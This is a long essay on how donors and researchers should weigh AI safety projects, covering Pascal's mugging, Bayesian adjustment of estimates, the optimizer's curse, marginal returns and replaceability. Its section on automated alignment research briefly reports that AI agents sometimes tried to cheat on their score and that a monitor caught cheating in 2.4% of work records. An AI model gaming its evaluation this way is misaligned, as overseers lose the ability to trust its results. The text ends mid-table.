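Suppose a $10,000 gift to a health charity would certainly save two lives, while the same gift to an AI project would have a one in a billion chance of preventing human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the second gift saves 8 lives in expectation. If the donor also counts a trillion future people, it saves about 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument seems safe to people who accept it. Even if a donor who counts future people had overestimated the chance a hundredfold, the AI gift would still save more lives in expectation.

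In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that he had met numerous people who claimed that "any imaginable probability of success" would put charities working to prevent extinction ahead of all others.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known objection takes its name from Blaise Pascal, who argued in the 17th century that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. Even 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer and is far smaller, is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high.

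The victim will naturally think the threat is almost certainly empty. But even if the victim gives it a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as there are letters in the Bible, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability barely reduces it. The stranger can always name a bigger number in a few words, so the threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Anyone who follows step 3 with estimates like these has to pay, and then pay the next stranger who makes a bigger threat.

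Yudkowsky raised the case because he worried that an AI might calculate like this, not to recommend paying, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. Pascal's original wager is easier to answer, since there are many possible gods and their infinite rewards can cancel out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ruled out that answer in *Pascal's mugging* (2009) by making the mugger's powers strictly finite, and in his version Pascal still hands over the wallet.

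One reader of Yudkowsky's post thought that the possibilities cancel out in the finite version too, because the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if the victim pays. Another replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict, and that with so many lives at stake, even the slightest imbalance decides the matter.

AI projects have a more ordinary version of this problem. In a 2011 call with Karnofsky, Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and major donor to the Singularity Institute, compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call and replied that the actions they associated with defusing the bomb might be the most likely to set it off. If a project has a one in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, someone has to be confident that its chance of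 causing one is smaller. Nobody can judge a difference that small, so step 2 is more questionable than it looks.

Pascal's mugging is an objection to one way of arguing for a project, and the project may have better arguments. The mugger offers no evidence, whereas people can study AI systems and check what a safety group produces. A group that argues it has a 5% chance of success is making an ordinary claim that may be wrong. Its argument starts to resemble the mugger's when it tells donors that they should give even if they think its chance of success is negligible.

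A commenter in the thread *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs* described how a group can end up accepting a Pascal's Wager. Someone claims there is a 50% probability that 10³⁰ people will die unless he gets a lot of money. The audience doesn't believe the 50% figure but pays anyway because the stakes are so high.

### The Singularity Institute rejected the argument too

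In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and other staff of the Singularity Institute, who checked his notes afterwards. He already agreed with them that unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that building a Friendly one first would be astronomically beneficial, but he doubted that the institute had the right team or approach. Some people had told him that this didn't matter, because the project was worthwhile even with an infinitesimal probability of success. He called that a Pascal's mugging and said he wouldn't endorse the institute unless it was credible and had a workable approach. The staff agreed, saying, "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't."

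So neither side thought that high stakes removed the need to estimate the odds. Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, so he wasn't arguing from a tiny number, and he compared himself to a terminally ill patient looking for a cure. But a large danger doesn't mean that any particular group has a large chance of reducing it. Karnofsky answered that people who understand a bomb too poorly for their ideas to help the bomb squad should work on something else.

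Yudkowsky was at least as firm. In the comment thread he promised to disown a talk given in support of the institute's work if it relied on a chance of 1 in 2,000 or less that Friendly AI would save the world. He said he didn't take on long-term projects at such odds, though he sometimes avoided dangers that small. He then watched the talk and found this calculation:

| Factor | Probability |
|---|---|
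| Someone eventually builds advanced AI | 80% |
| Without safeguards, it kills everyone | 80% |
| People manage to make safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is the reason they manage | 30% |

The product is 7.7%, which the talk gave as 7%. Yudkowsky didn't endorse every factor, but he thought 7% was a perfectly good reason to act and compared it to the odds of an internet start-up. His critic in the thread objected to the last factor, 30%. For a donor, this has to be the probability that humanity survives if this organisation gets funding and dies if it doesn't, and the critic thought hardly anyone could be 30% sure of having picked such an organisation. The objection is fair, and Yudkowsky's defence of the 30%, that any later success would probably owe something to MIRI, doesn't answer it.

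Yudkowsky has also given a practical reason for not arguing from tiny odds. He thinks that some ways of reducing the risk of extinction have at least a medium chance of working, and that these should beat the long shots wherever both compete for the same money. This matters a great deal for someone comparing a small project with a larger rival. If both might prevent the same catastrophe, its value V is on both sides of the comparison:

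p₁V > p₂V only if p₁ > p₂

However large V is, it doesn't make the project with the lower probability of success the better choice. The argument from vast stakes may favour AI safety over a health charity, but it gives a donor no reason to prefer a small AI safety group to a big one.

In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a reader who thought MIRI's chance was very low saw no reason to donate if, as Yudkowsky held, one shouldn't multiply a low chance by a huge benefit. Shulman took an intermediate position in the same discussion. He thought a 10% probability of saving a world that would otherwise be lost was "far above the threshold for action". His own estimate for MIRI was lower, but he thought the value of pursuing the work rose continuously as evidence accumulated. A continuous scale is easier to defend than a sharp line at 1 in 2,000, which would make a project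 worthless if somebody revised its odds from 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 2,100.

### A project's chance and one person's share of it

Even when a project has good odds, each contributor has only a very small effect. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe, 1,000 staff and a budget of $100 million (these numbers are invented). If only the staff mattered, and all equally, each would account for a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If only money mattered, each dollar would account for a 1 in a billion chance. Both averages are below the odds at which Yudkowsky said he would refuse to take part.

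He didn't think the objection applied to these shares, because in a large effort that either succeeds or fails, each added dollar can only raise the chance of success by a tiny amount. He considered the reasoning Pascalian only when the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability and someone uses the huge payoff to shut down discussion of alternatives.

Voting supports him. *Most small probabilities aren’t Pascalian* discusses a rough rule that puts the chance of casting the decisive vote at k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is. In a close election with 10 million voters, the chance is about one in a million. If the better party would benefit each of 10 million people by an invented $500, the expected value of a vote is

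(10 ÷ 10,000,000) × 10,000,000 × $500 = $5,000

although the voter's own expected gain is a twentieth of a cent. The size of the electorate cancels out because the benefit grows as fast as the chance shrinks. A rule against acting on one-in-a-million chances would tell people who care about their fellow citizens to vote in small elections and stay at home for big ones. And if everyone followed it, nobody would decide the big ones.

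Likewise, if all 1,000 staff of the invented project refused to join because a 1 in 10,000 chance was too small, they would give up a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe. This suggests telling the cases apart by asking what would happen if many more people did the same thing. A million extra voters can swing an election, and enough capable staff can give a research project a reasonable chance of success. But if a million people each give the mugger five dollars, he is no more likely to have magic powers. A project whose chance would stay at one in a billion however many people joined is much more like the mugger.

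The comparison with voting has limits, though. Somebody always wins an election, and past results show how often elections are close, while nobody has comparable records for preventing an AI catastrophe. Voting also takes about an hour, while a career takes decades. The voting example shows that having only a small personal share in the outcome is no reason to refuse, but the researcher still needs grounds for thinking the project as a whole has a decent chance of success.

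### Pulling rough estimates towards a prior

Karnofsky's 2011 post also gives a statistical reply that doesn't require rejecting expected value. He argued that people who multiply several guesses together should combine the product with a prior, meaning what they would have expected before they saw the estimate. They shouldn't treat the product itself as the expected value, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.

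His simplest example compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer's total, all rated at the site's average, which was then 3.66. The same method would give the first restaurant a score of about 3.97 and the second 4.70.

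Estimates of a charity's value don't come with a number of reviews, so GiveWell used the likely size of the error instead. Amodei worked out the mathematics. Suppose the prior is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely values spread around the mean. An estimate x has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The adjusted value is then an average of μ and x, weighted by the inverse of each variance:

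adjusted value = (μ/σ² + x/s²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/s²)

In an invented example, a donor expects a typical project to achieve 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst estimates that a new AI project achieves 100 units, with an error of 10. The adjusted value is (1 + 1) ÷ 1.01, or about 2. It depends heavily on the error:

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value of an estimate of 100 |
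|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 |

Karnofsky applied the formula to the mugger. He used a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assumed that the error in an extravagant claim is as large as the claim itself, X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.001 when X is 1,000, so a bigger threat deserves less attention. If we instead assume a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless, its expected value is 0.0001X, which grows without limit as the mugger raises X, even though people often think this assumption is very cautious.

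This works only if the normal curve describes the possibilities well. Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the charity group Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that people should adjust rough estimates, but thought that neither a normal nor a log-normal curve was right for the mugger. A normal curve makes extreme values almost impossible before anybody has looked at a project. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, it practically rules out a project worth 100.

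A different prior can reverse the result. Suppose the donor thinks that 99.9% of projects are worth 1 unit and 0.1% are worth 100. If a project is then estimated at 100 with an error of 10, it is almost certainly one of the rare good ones, because the estimate for a project worth 1 would have to be almost ten standard deviations too high. The adjusted value would be almost exactly 100, where the normal prior gave 2. If the error were 100, the adjusted value would be only about 1.2. When an estimate is so far from what the donor expected, the donor should suspect that either the prior or the stated error is wrong, but can't tell which from the formula.

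Karnofsky wrote that he was more confident in his intuitions than in the Bayesian framework for adjusting estimates, and that people usually can't put reasonable numbers on the prior or the estimate's error. He relied on rougher habits, such as asking for more evidence when somebody wants more from him, and trusting a conclusion more when several unrelated arguments support it. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further and argues that adjusting the estimate isn't enough. If two actions have the same final probability of success, people should be more hesitant to take the one with shakier reasoning behind it.

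A small AI project can gain more by improving its evidence than by claiming a larger benefit. It can't do much about the donor's prior, but it can reduce the error in its estimate by publishing results that outsiders can check. In the invented example, cutting the error from 10 to 1 raises the adjusted value from 2 to 50.5, even though the original estimate stays the same.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

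Rough estimates cause another problem when someone compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option will usually turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because the highest estimate tends to belong to an option that is good, overestimated, or both.

Luke Muehlhauser, who later directed the Singularity Institute, explained this in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* and used Karnofsky's scepticism about AI charities as one of his examples. If several options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three estimates will average about 0.85, and the highest of 30 will average about 2. A donor who compares 30 worthless projects should therefore expect at least one to look quite good.

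The choice may still be sound. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's account, describes the curse as overoptimism about the value of the chosen option. If all the options have the same prior and equally large errors, adjusting the estimates lowers the high ones but keeps the order the same, so the donor picks the same project and expects less of it.

The order can change when some estimates are rougher than others, as they will be when a donor compares an established group with a new one. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a choice between well-studied and speculative projects that were equally good on average, but the estimates for the speculative ones had errors four times as large. The project with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly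 twice as many lives on average as choosing the highest estimate.

That doesn't make certainty valuable in itself. titotal points out that a person can be extremely sure that buying themselves an Xbox will save no lives. The curse also matters less when projects differ enormously, because the real differences then outweigh the errors. Many people in AI safety think that projects differ this much. But someone who looks through dozens of causes and organisations and settles on a tiny group with an astronomical estimate has made the kind of choice that produces the largest disappointments, and should lower the estimate before comparing it with a larger rival's.

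### The case for following tiny probabilities

Fanaticism is the view that for any certain benefit, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, some prize is valuable enough that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the certain benefit. Some philosophers think this view may be right, though many people find it absurd.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024) showed in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* how hard it is to avoid preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a certain but smaller one. In an example with invented numbers, someone can choose between a certain benefit and a 99% chance of one ten times as large. Taking the gamble seems reasonable. They can then repeatedly swap their gamble for one with a prize ten times as large and 99% of the previous chance of winning. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after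 2,000 swaps the chance of getting anything is about one in 540 million.

A person can accept where the swaps lead, which is fanatical. They can refuse a swap, which means turning down an arbitrarily larger prize to avoid a slight increase in risk. Or they can deny that A must be better than C when A is better than B and B is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas found all three options unattractive and argued that every theory must accept at least one. Hayden Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argued that fanaticism is the least bad. One of his reasons is that people who reject it may have to let their choices depend on things they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt.

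Critics would refuse to give up a likelier benefit for a very small chance of a larger one. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) argues that some probabilities are too small to care about because they violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but concedes that any exact cut-off is a little arbitrary. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* (2025) reviews several possible cut-offs, including one based on a "leverage" penalty, which makes a claim less probable the more people's fates would depend on one person if it were true. With this penalty, even evidence that seems persuasive might not convince anyone that so many people's fates really depended on them.

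*Thresholds* also cites a 2020 argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which starts from a weaker rule than maximising expected value: don't choose an option if another stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney argued that, because people are already uncertain about how good the world will be whatever they do, this rule can allow them to ignore sufficiently small probabilities of extreme outcomes.

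The paradox is a problem for anyone who automatically dismisses tiny chances, and every cut-off that critics have proposed looks arbitrary. But fanaticism is a poor argument for funding a small AI project. A donor who accepts it can't settle on a project with a one in a billion chance of saving humanity, because somebody can always describe a project that is less likely to succeed but has a far greater payoff, and fanaticism implies that the donor should fund that one instead.

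## What one more person or dollar adds

Someone who joins or funds a project adds one person or some money to a group that would mostly carry on without them. A group that is already very likely to succeed may gain almost nothing from its next recruit, while a weaker group may gain a lot. The better project overall can therefore be the worse one to join or fund.

Suppose a project with 10 staff and a rival with 1,000 are both looking for a reliable way to detect when an AI model is hiding its goals. The project has a 1% chance of finding one and the rival has a 20% chance (all these numbers are invented). The rival is 20 times as likely to succeed but has 100 times as many people, so its average chance of success per person is a fifth of the project's. These averages don't measure how much an eleventh or a 1,001st person would add. That depends on how the chance of success grows with staff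 size, and different assumptions about this give very different answers.

### Logarithmic returns

People usually start with the problems that promise the most for the least effort, which leaves harder or less useful ones for whoever comes later. A simple formula for this is

V(n) = c ln n

where n is the number of people and c reflects how valuable the work is. Each doubling adds the same amount, so growing from 10 people to 20 achieves as much as growing from 1,000 to 2,000. One more person adds

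c ln((n + 1) ÷ n)

which is 0.0953c in the group of 10 and 0.0010c in the group of 1,000. The newcomer is worth about 95 times as much to the small project.

Cotton-Barratt (2015, *Part 4*) expects what he calls the law of logarithmic returns to hold wherever people face many unrelated, one-off problems, as in research, lobbying and industrial innovation. His evidence includes drug approvals and the history of research progress, so it supports the law better for whole fields than for single employers.

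The rival's better tools and computing power could offset this difference only if they made each added person about 95 times as effective. If they make everyone at the rival k times as fast, the newcomer adds no more than before. The rival's output becomes c ln(kn), so the newcomer adds c ln(1,001k ÷ 1,000k), in which k cancels out. This happens because the rival has already got further through the same list of problems, and the newcomer starts from there. Better tools make the newcomer more valuable only if they raise c, for example by letting people study behaviour that appears only in the largest models.

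The small project's advantage has a similar limit. If both groups work on the same problems, the relevant n is 1,010, and an extra person adds about 0.001c in either group. The factor of 95 comes from doing neglected work, so the small group has it only if it does something the rival doesn't. In *How Good Is NLP?*, a paper on language technology, Jin, Chauhan and colleagues (2021) ask which topic a researcher should choose rather than which employer. They multiply a topic's social impact by the researcher's chance of succeeding at it, and also consider how far a unit of the researcher's effort would advance it. They concede that nobody can calculate these terms directly.

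A company's size can also be a poor guide to how many people work on safety there. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Anthropic has thousands of employees, but the 2025 count of the field's staff found only 40 of them working on technical safety, compared with 31 people at METR. If those are the right groups to compare, and they work on separate problems of equal value, one more person adds only 1.3 times as much at METR as at Anthropic.

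The formula breaks down for very small groups. It makes the first person infinitely valuable, because ln 0 is minus infinity, whereas someone working alone may achieve nothing. If an evaluation of a frontier model takes at least eight people, the first seven add nothing until an eighth joins, so anyone considering a project below its minimum viable size has to guess whether others will join too. Returns can also increase for a while above that minimum. An operations manager who made each of ten researchers 20% more productive would add as much as two more researchers.

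### Two attempts at the same result

Now suppose that the groups work separately and that one success is enough. If the project's chance is a and the rival's is b, the chance that at least one of them finds the detection method is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the project's chance of success (a) is 1% and the rival's (b) is 20%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 20.8%. Each percentage point added to a raises that chance by only (1 − b), here 0.8 points, because the rival would have succeeded anyway in 20% of cases. Each point added to b raises it by (1 − a), or 0.99 points.

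If one more person raised either chance by the same amount, the rival would be the slightly better place to work. But suppose they would add 0.1 percentage points to the project's chance or 0.01 points to the rival's. The combined chance then rises by 0.08 points if they join the project and 0.0099 if they join the rival, so the project is about eight times better. If the rival's chance were 90%, the two choices would be almost equal. Someone who trusts the rival to succeed therefore has less reason to support an alternative, even if they think as highly of it as its keenest supporters do.

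Real attempts are rarely independent, since researchers read the same papers and study similar models. Suppose both groups rely on the assumption that hidden goals leave a recognisable trace inside a model, which has a 25% chance of being true. If it is false, both fail. To keep overall chances of 1% for the project and 20% for the other group, they must succeed 4% and 80% of the time when it is true. Raising the project's overall chance by 0.1 percentage points then raises the chance that at least one group succeeds by only 0.02 points, compared with 0.08 if the attempts were independent. The project would add more if it relied on a different assumption, and the full 0.1 points if its method worked only where the other group's failed.

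If each group is building its own AI and either AI could cause a catastrophe, both groups have to succeed at safety. The chance of that is ab, where a and b are the two groups' chances of success. Raising a by some amount increases the chance that both succeed by b times that amount, while raising b by the same amount increases it by a times that amount. The same improvement therefore does more good at whichever group is less likely to be safe.

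### A contest that one group wins

A race to build advanced AI, like the one the Singularity Institute entered in 2000, may have only one winner. If each group's chance of winning is proportional to its size, a 10-person project competing with a 1,000-person rival has a chance of 10 ÷ 1,010, or 0.990%. An eleventh person raises that to 11 ÷ 1,011, or 1.088%, a gain of about 0.098 percentage points. The same person would raise the rival's chance by only about 0.001 points.

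That looks like another large advantage for the small group, but the rival loses exactly what the project gains. If both winners would be equally good, the person's choice changes nothing. The benefit of joining the project is

0.00098 × (value if the project wins − value if the rival wins)

and is positive only if a victory for the rival would be worth less.

If a third competitor, a careless developer with 1,000 staff, is also in the contest, the two careful groups together have a 50.25% chance of winning. One more person raises this by about 0.025 percentage points, whichever of the two groups they join.

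Proportional odds also overstate a small competitor's chances when size brings increasing returns. A group that is ahead may attract more money, computing power and talent, which put it further ahead. If the chances in the two-group contest were proportional to the square of each group's size, the project's chance would be about 0.01%, and an eleventh person would add 0.002 percentage points instead of 0.098.

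### Replaceability

These models treat the newcomer as an extra person, but a group with a vacancy would usually have hired someone else. Replaceability is how much of a person's work someone else would have done in the same post. 80,000 Hours promoted the idea in its early years, and its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) corrects how people were using it.

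Some readers concluded that they would achieve little at a good nonprofit because someone else would do the job if they didn't. The organisation still thought a person's real impact is smaller than it appears, but pointed out that nobody knows how much smaller. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. The top candidate may also be much better than the next one, who is free to do something useful elsewhere if the top candidate takes the job.

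A formula can include all of these corrections. Let y be the value of the person's work in the post and r the value of the runner-up's. Let q be the chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, and e the value of what the runner-up does after missing out. Taking the job adds

y − (1 − q)(r − e)

In the earlier example of a job at Anthropic, y was 10 and r was 8, so the person added 2 units when q and e were zero. If q, the chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, is 30%, and e, the value of the runner-up's work elsewhere, is 3 units, the person adds 10 − 0.7 × (8 − 3), or 6.5 units. These numbers are also invented, but they show how much the answer depends on facts that an applicant seldom knows. The value of e is the hardest to estimate, because the runner-up may take a job from a third person, who takes one from a fourth, and each person in this chain is less likely than the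 last to work on AI safety.

*Replaceability arguments are overblown* accepts counterfactual reasoning in general but calls the replaceability argument "highly suspect". Benjamin Todd replied in a comment that people often misuse the argument to claim that a harmful career has no net direct impact, and that 80,000 Hours had never said this. But in a 2015 post, 80,000 Hours admitted that it had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It apologised because it feared it had put people off working at good organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

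The critics are right that replaceability alone is a poor reason to dismiss a job, but it is a good reason to ask the employer, as 80,000 Hours recommends, what would happen to the post if the applicant said no. A small project that has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable has a high q. A famous company with several excellent finalists has a low one, though whoever takes the job may free a strong runner-up to work elsewhere. Someone who starts a project that nobody else would have started is hardly replaceable, but the project may still duplicate another group's work.

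### Room for more funding

Money can be replaceable too, because the project that receives a gift may have had another source. If a donor's $100,000 fills a gap that Coefficient Giving would have filled a month later, the project ends up with the same budget, and the donor has in effect paid for whatever Coefficient Giving does with the $100,000 it saved. In its 2015 post, 80,000 Hours argued that people who give away 30% or more of their income are not replaceable as donors, because so few others give that much, but their gifts to a particular project can still be replaceable.

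An organisation's room for more funding is how much more money it could use well. The limit may be the supply of good candidates, managers' time to supervise new staff or the number of worthwhile experiments. Coefficient Giving made part of Resolution's grant depend on hiring success and computing needs, so it didn't have to guess in advance how much the new group could use.

Donors to the Singularity Institute often compared it with the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, which closed in 2024. Shulman estimated that about $200,000 would pay for a two-year research post there. Recent recruits were less productive than Bostrom on average, and some had done almost nothing on existential risk, so donors couldn't expect that sum to fund a second Bostrom. A participant in the same discussion guessed that it took two or three hires to get one researcher of the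 standard of Toby Ord or Anders Sandberg, both of whom worked there. At $200,000 per hire, two years of such a researcher's work would cost $400,000 to $600,000.

However, later dollars would not necessarily do less good than earlier ones. The institute said it lacked unrestricted money and had to seek academic grants for topics it considered less important. An unrestricted gift could therefore let existing staff return to the work they thought mattered most, and might do more good than the average dollar already in the budget. A donor who wanted more easily tracked results could pay for a post specifically on machine intelligence.

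Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the expected money, so a project may lack funding only because that one organisation turned it down. This weakens the general argument against being the marginal donor, which is that whatever still needs a gift is probably the weakest work in the field because the best researchers find money first. That argument would be convincing if many funders judged quality well and independently.

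### What company teams already study

If a small group's advantage lies in neglected work, a contributor needs to know what the larger rivals are doing. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and looked on a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They assigned each of the 80 papers they found to the best fit among 11 areas.

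| Area | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Better ways to train models on people's judgements | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out what the numbers inside a model represent | 19 |
| Robustness | Reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measuring and reducing attempts to gain power | 3 |
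| Honest AI | Getting models to report what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | New kinds of AI with stronger grounds for trust | 2 |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Building models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control | Limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 |

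The two largest areas account for 50 of the 80 papers. To guess whether this concentration would change, Delaney and colleagues asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback does well on all three, since it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful.

They expected three areas to stay neglected. Model organisms of misalignment could alarm the public, encourage new regulation and increase a company's legal liability by showing that it knew about a danger. Failures involving several companies' AI systems are hard to blame on any one company, which weakens the incentive to study multi-agent safety. Safety by design would take a long time to pay off and might mean abandoning the technology that the companies sell. By contrast, they expected the companies to adopt AI control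 methods if outsiders showed that they worked.

The zeros overstate how neglected these areas are, because the study could not count unpublished research and its search missed some of Google DeepMind's work on how AI systems cooperate. Researchers at Anthropic had pioneered work on model organisms despite the incentives against it. The study also did not judge which areas were most promising, and an area may be empty because good researchers have looked at it and found nothing to do.

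Newer counts cover more papers but measure slightly different things. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classifies 20% of companies' generative AI papers (255 of 1,272) as safety and reliability work, compared with 14% of universities' (438 of 3,140). The companies concentrated on alignment, testing and evaluation, and published little about governance or problems that appear after release.

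*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to classify publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by their titles. The share about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. The fall at Anthropic might only mean that it had begun to write more about its products, because the count gives a short blog post the same weight as a major research project.

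*Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 safety papers by all kinds of authors from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 761 are about interpretability, while control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk have only 28 combined. If the value of each group's papers were c times the logarithm of their number, with the same c for both groups, one more paper would be worth about 27 times as much in the smaller group, but nobody knows whether c is the same. Nearly all of these papers also come from machine-learning and language-technology venues, so the count misses work published as reports or blog posts, as METR's often is. Still, control, which the 2024 study expected companies to take up, remains rare at conferences. Among 2,328 safety papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026, nine were about control and five about model organisms.

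Counting papers can also lead a contributor away from useful work. Companies already publish on safety evaluations, but Delaney and colleagues thought outsiders should work on them too, because a company has an incentive to design tests that its own models will pass. An independent evaluation can be valuable even if it repeats one the company has done.

### When AI systems do the research

All of these estimates assume that people do the research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for ways to have a weak AI model train a stronger one, a stand-in for humans supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score was how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance the training closed. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days. The copies of Claude then reached 97% in five more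 days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

That is $22 an hour, compared with roughly $125 to $225 an hour for METR's advertised salaries, assuming a 2,000-hour year. But the problem suited automation unusually well because it had a single score, and the agents sometimes tried to cheat on it. The agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system.

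This last obstacle looked smaller by August 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. More impressively, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 took 60 hours to close 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. The figure for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released was 72%. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

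The runner-up in the replaceability formula may now be an AI agent that costs $22 an hour, at least for a well-defined experiment. A person who mainly runs such experiments adds much less than they would have a few years ago. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that carrying out research took almost no human time, though it still used computing power. People kept an advantage in choosing problems and judging which results to trust. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 coding sessions, similarly found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, and that Claude did more work per instruction for those who knew the subject better.

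In March, Africa (2026) concluded in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that funders should stop paying for people to carry out experiments and instead fund senior researchers who can turn vague worries into precise questions. Africa thought AI was unlikely to replace that kind of judgement within 18 months, but there is already some evidence that AI is getting better at it. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked Claude models what to do next. Its best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test only covered moments when the human had chosen badly, so it does not show that Claude has better judgement overall. Still, the improvement is a reason not to plan a whole career on the assumption that AI will stay bad at this kind of judgement.

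Automation also favours groups with a lot of computing power. Suppose a group's research output is

h^α × C^(1 − α)

where h is its number of people, C is its computing power and α is how much the work depends on people. Give the small project one unit of computing per person and the rival 100. If α is 0.5, one more person adds about ten times as much output at the rival. If automation reduces α to 0.1, they add more than 60 times as much. The newcomer adds less than before at the small project and more at the rival, because each person there can direct so many more machines.

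The companies' lead is probably growing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was speeding up the company's research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The finding is about making models more capable, and safety research may not have sped up as much. But Delaney and colleagues noted that company safety teams can often use models that outsiders cannot yet buy.

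However, the rival's extra output adds less value if it uses its computing power on problems it has nearly exhausted. Logarithmic returns then cancel much of the advantage, as they did with faster tools. Small groups can also buy the same kind of help. Many nonprofits can afford an $18,000 experiment, and Anthropic has released the software that ran its August study.

People can still be cheaper than AI for difficult improvements. The Decoder reported on a METR test in which six AI models tried to speed up a program that people had already heavily optimised. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, though METR considered that figure very uncertain. The agents were cheaper only for small gains, and they lost that advantage once the total cost reached a threshold between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model.

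For donors, automation makes money a better substitute for people. The lowest salary in METR's advertisement, $250,000, would pay for about 14 experiments like the one in April. A group with good ideas and little computing power might gain more from those experiments than from another researcher, but a group whose agents already produce more results than its staff can check would gain more from the researcher.

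## Judging organisations by their record

What an organisation did with the people and money it had is often the best evidence of what it would do with more. Anyone can look up its papers, events and accounts, but can only guess at its future output. The hard part is deciding which past activities count as achievements and whether the organisation will keep doing the same kind of work.

### Two institutes compared

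In 2011 a donor wanted to know whether the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) made better use of his money. In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, Kaj Sotala (2011) took FHI's figures from its achievement report and compiled the Singularity Institute's from its blog and website. He left out successful fundraising drives and new hires because he wanted to compare what each group had produced.

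| Measure, 2008 to 2010 | Future of Humanity Institute | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
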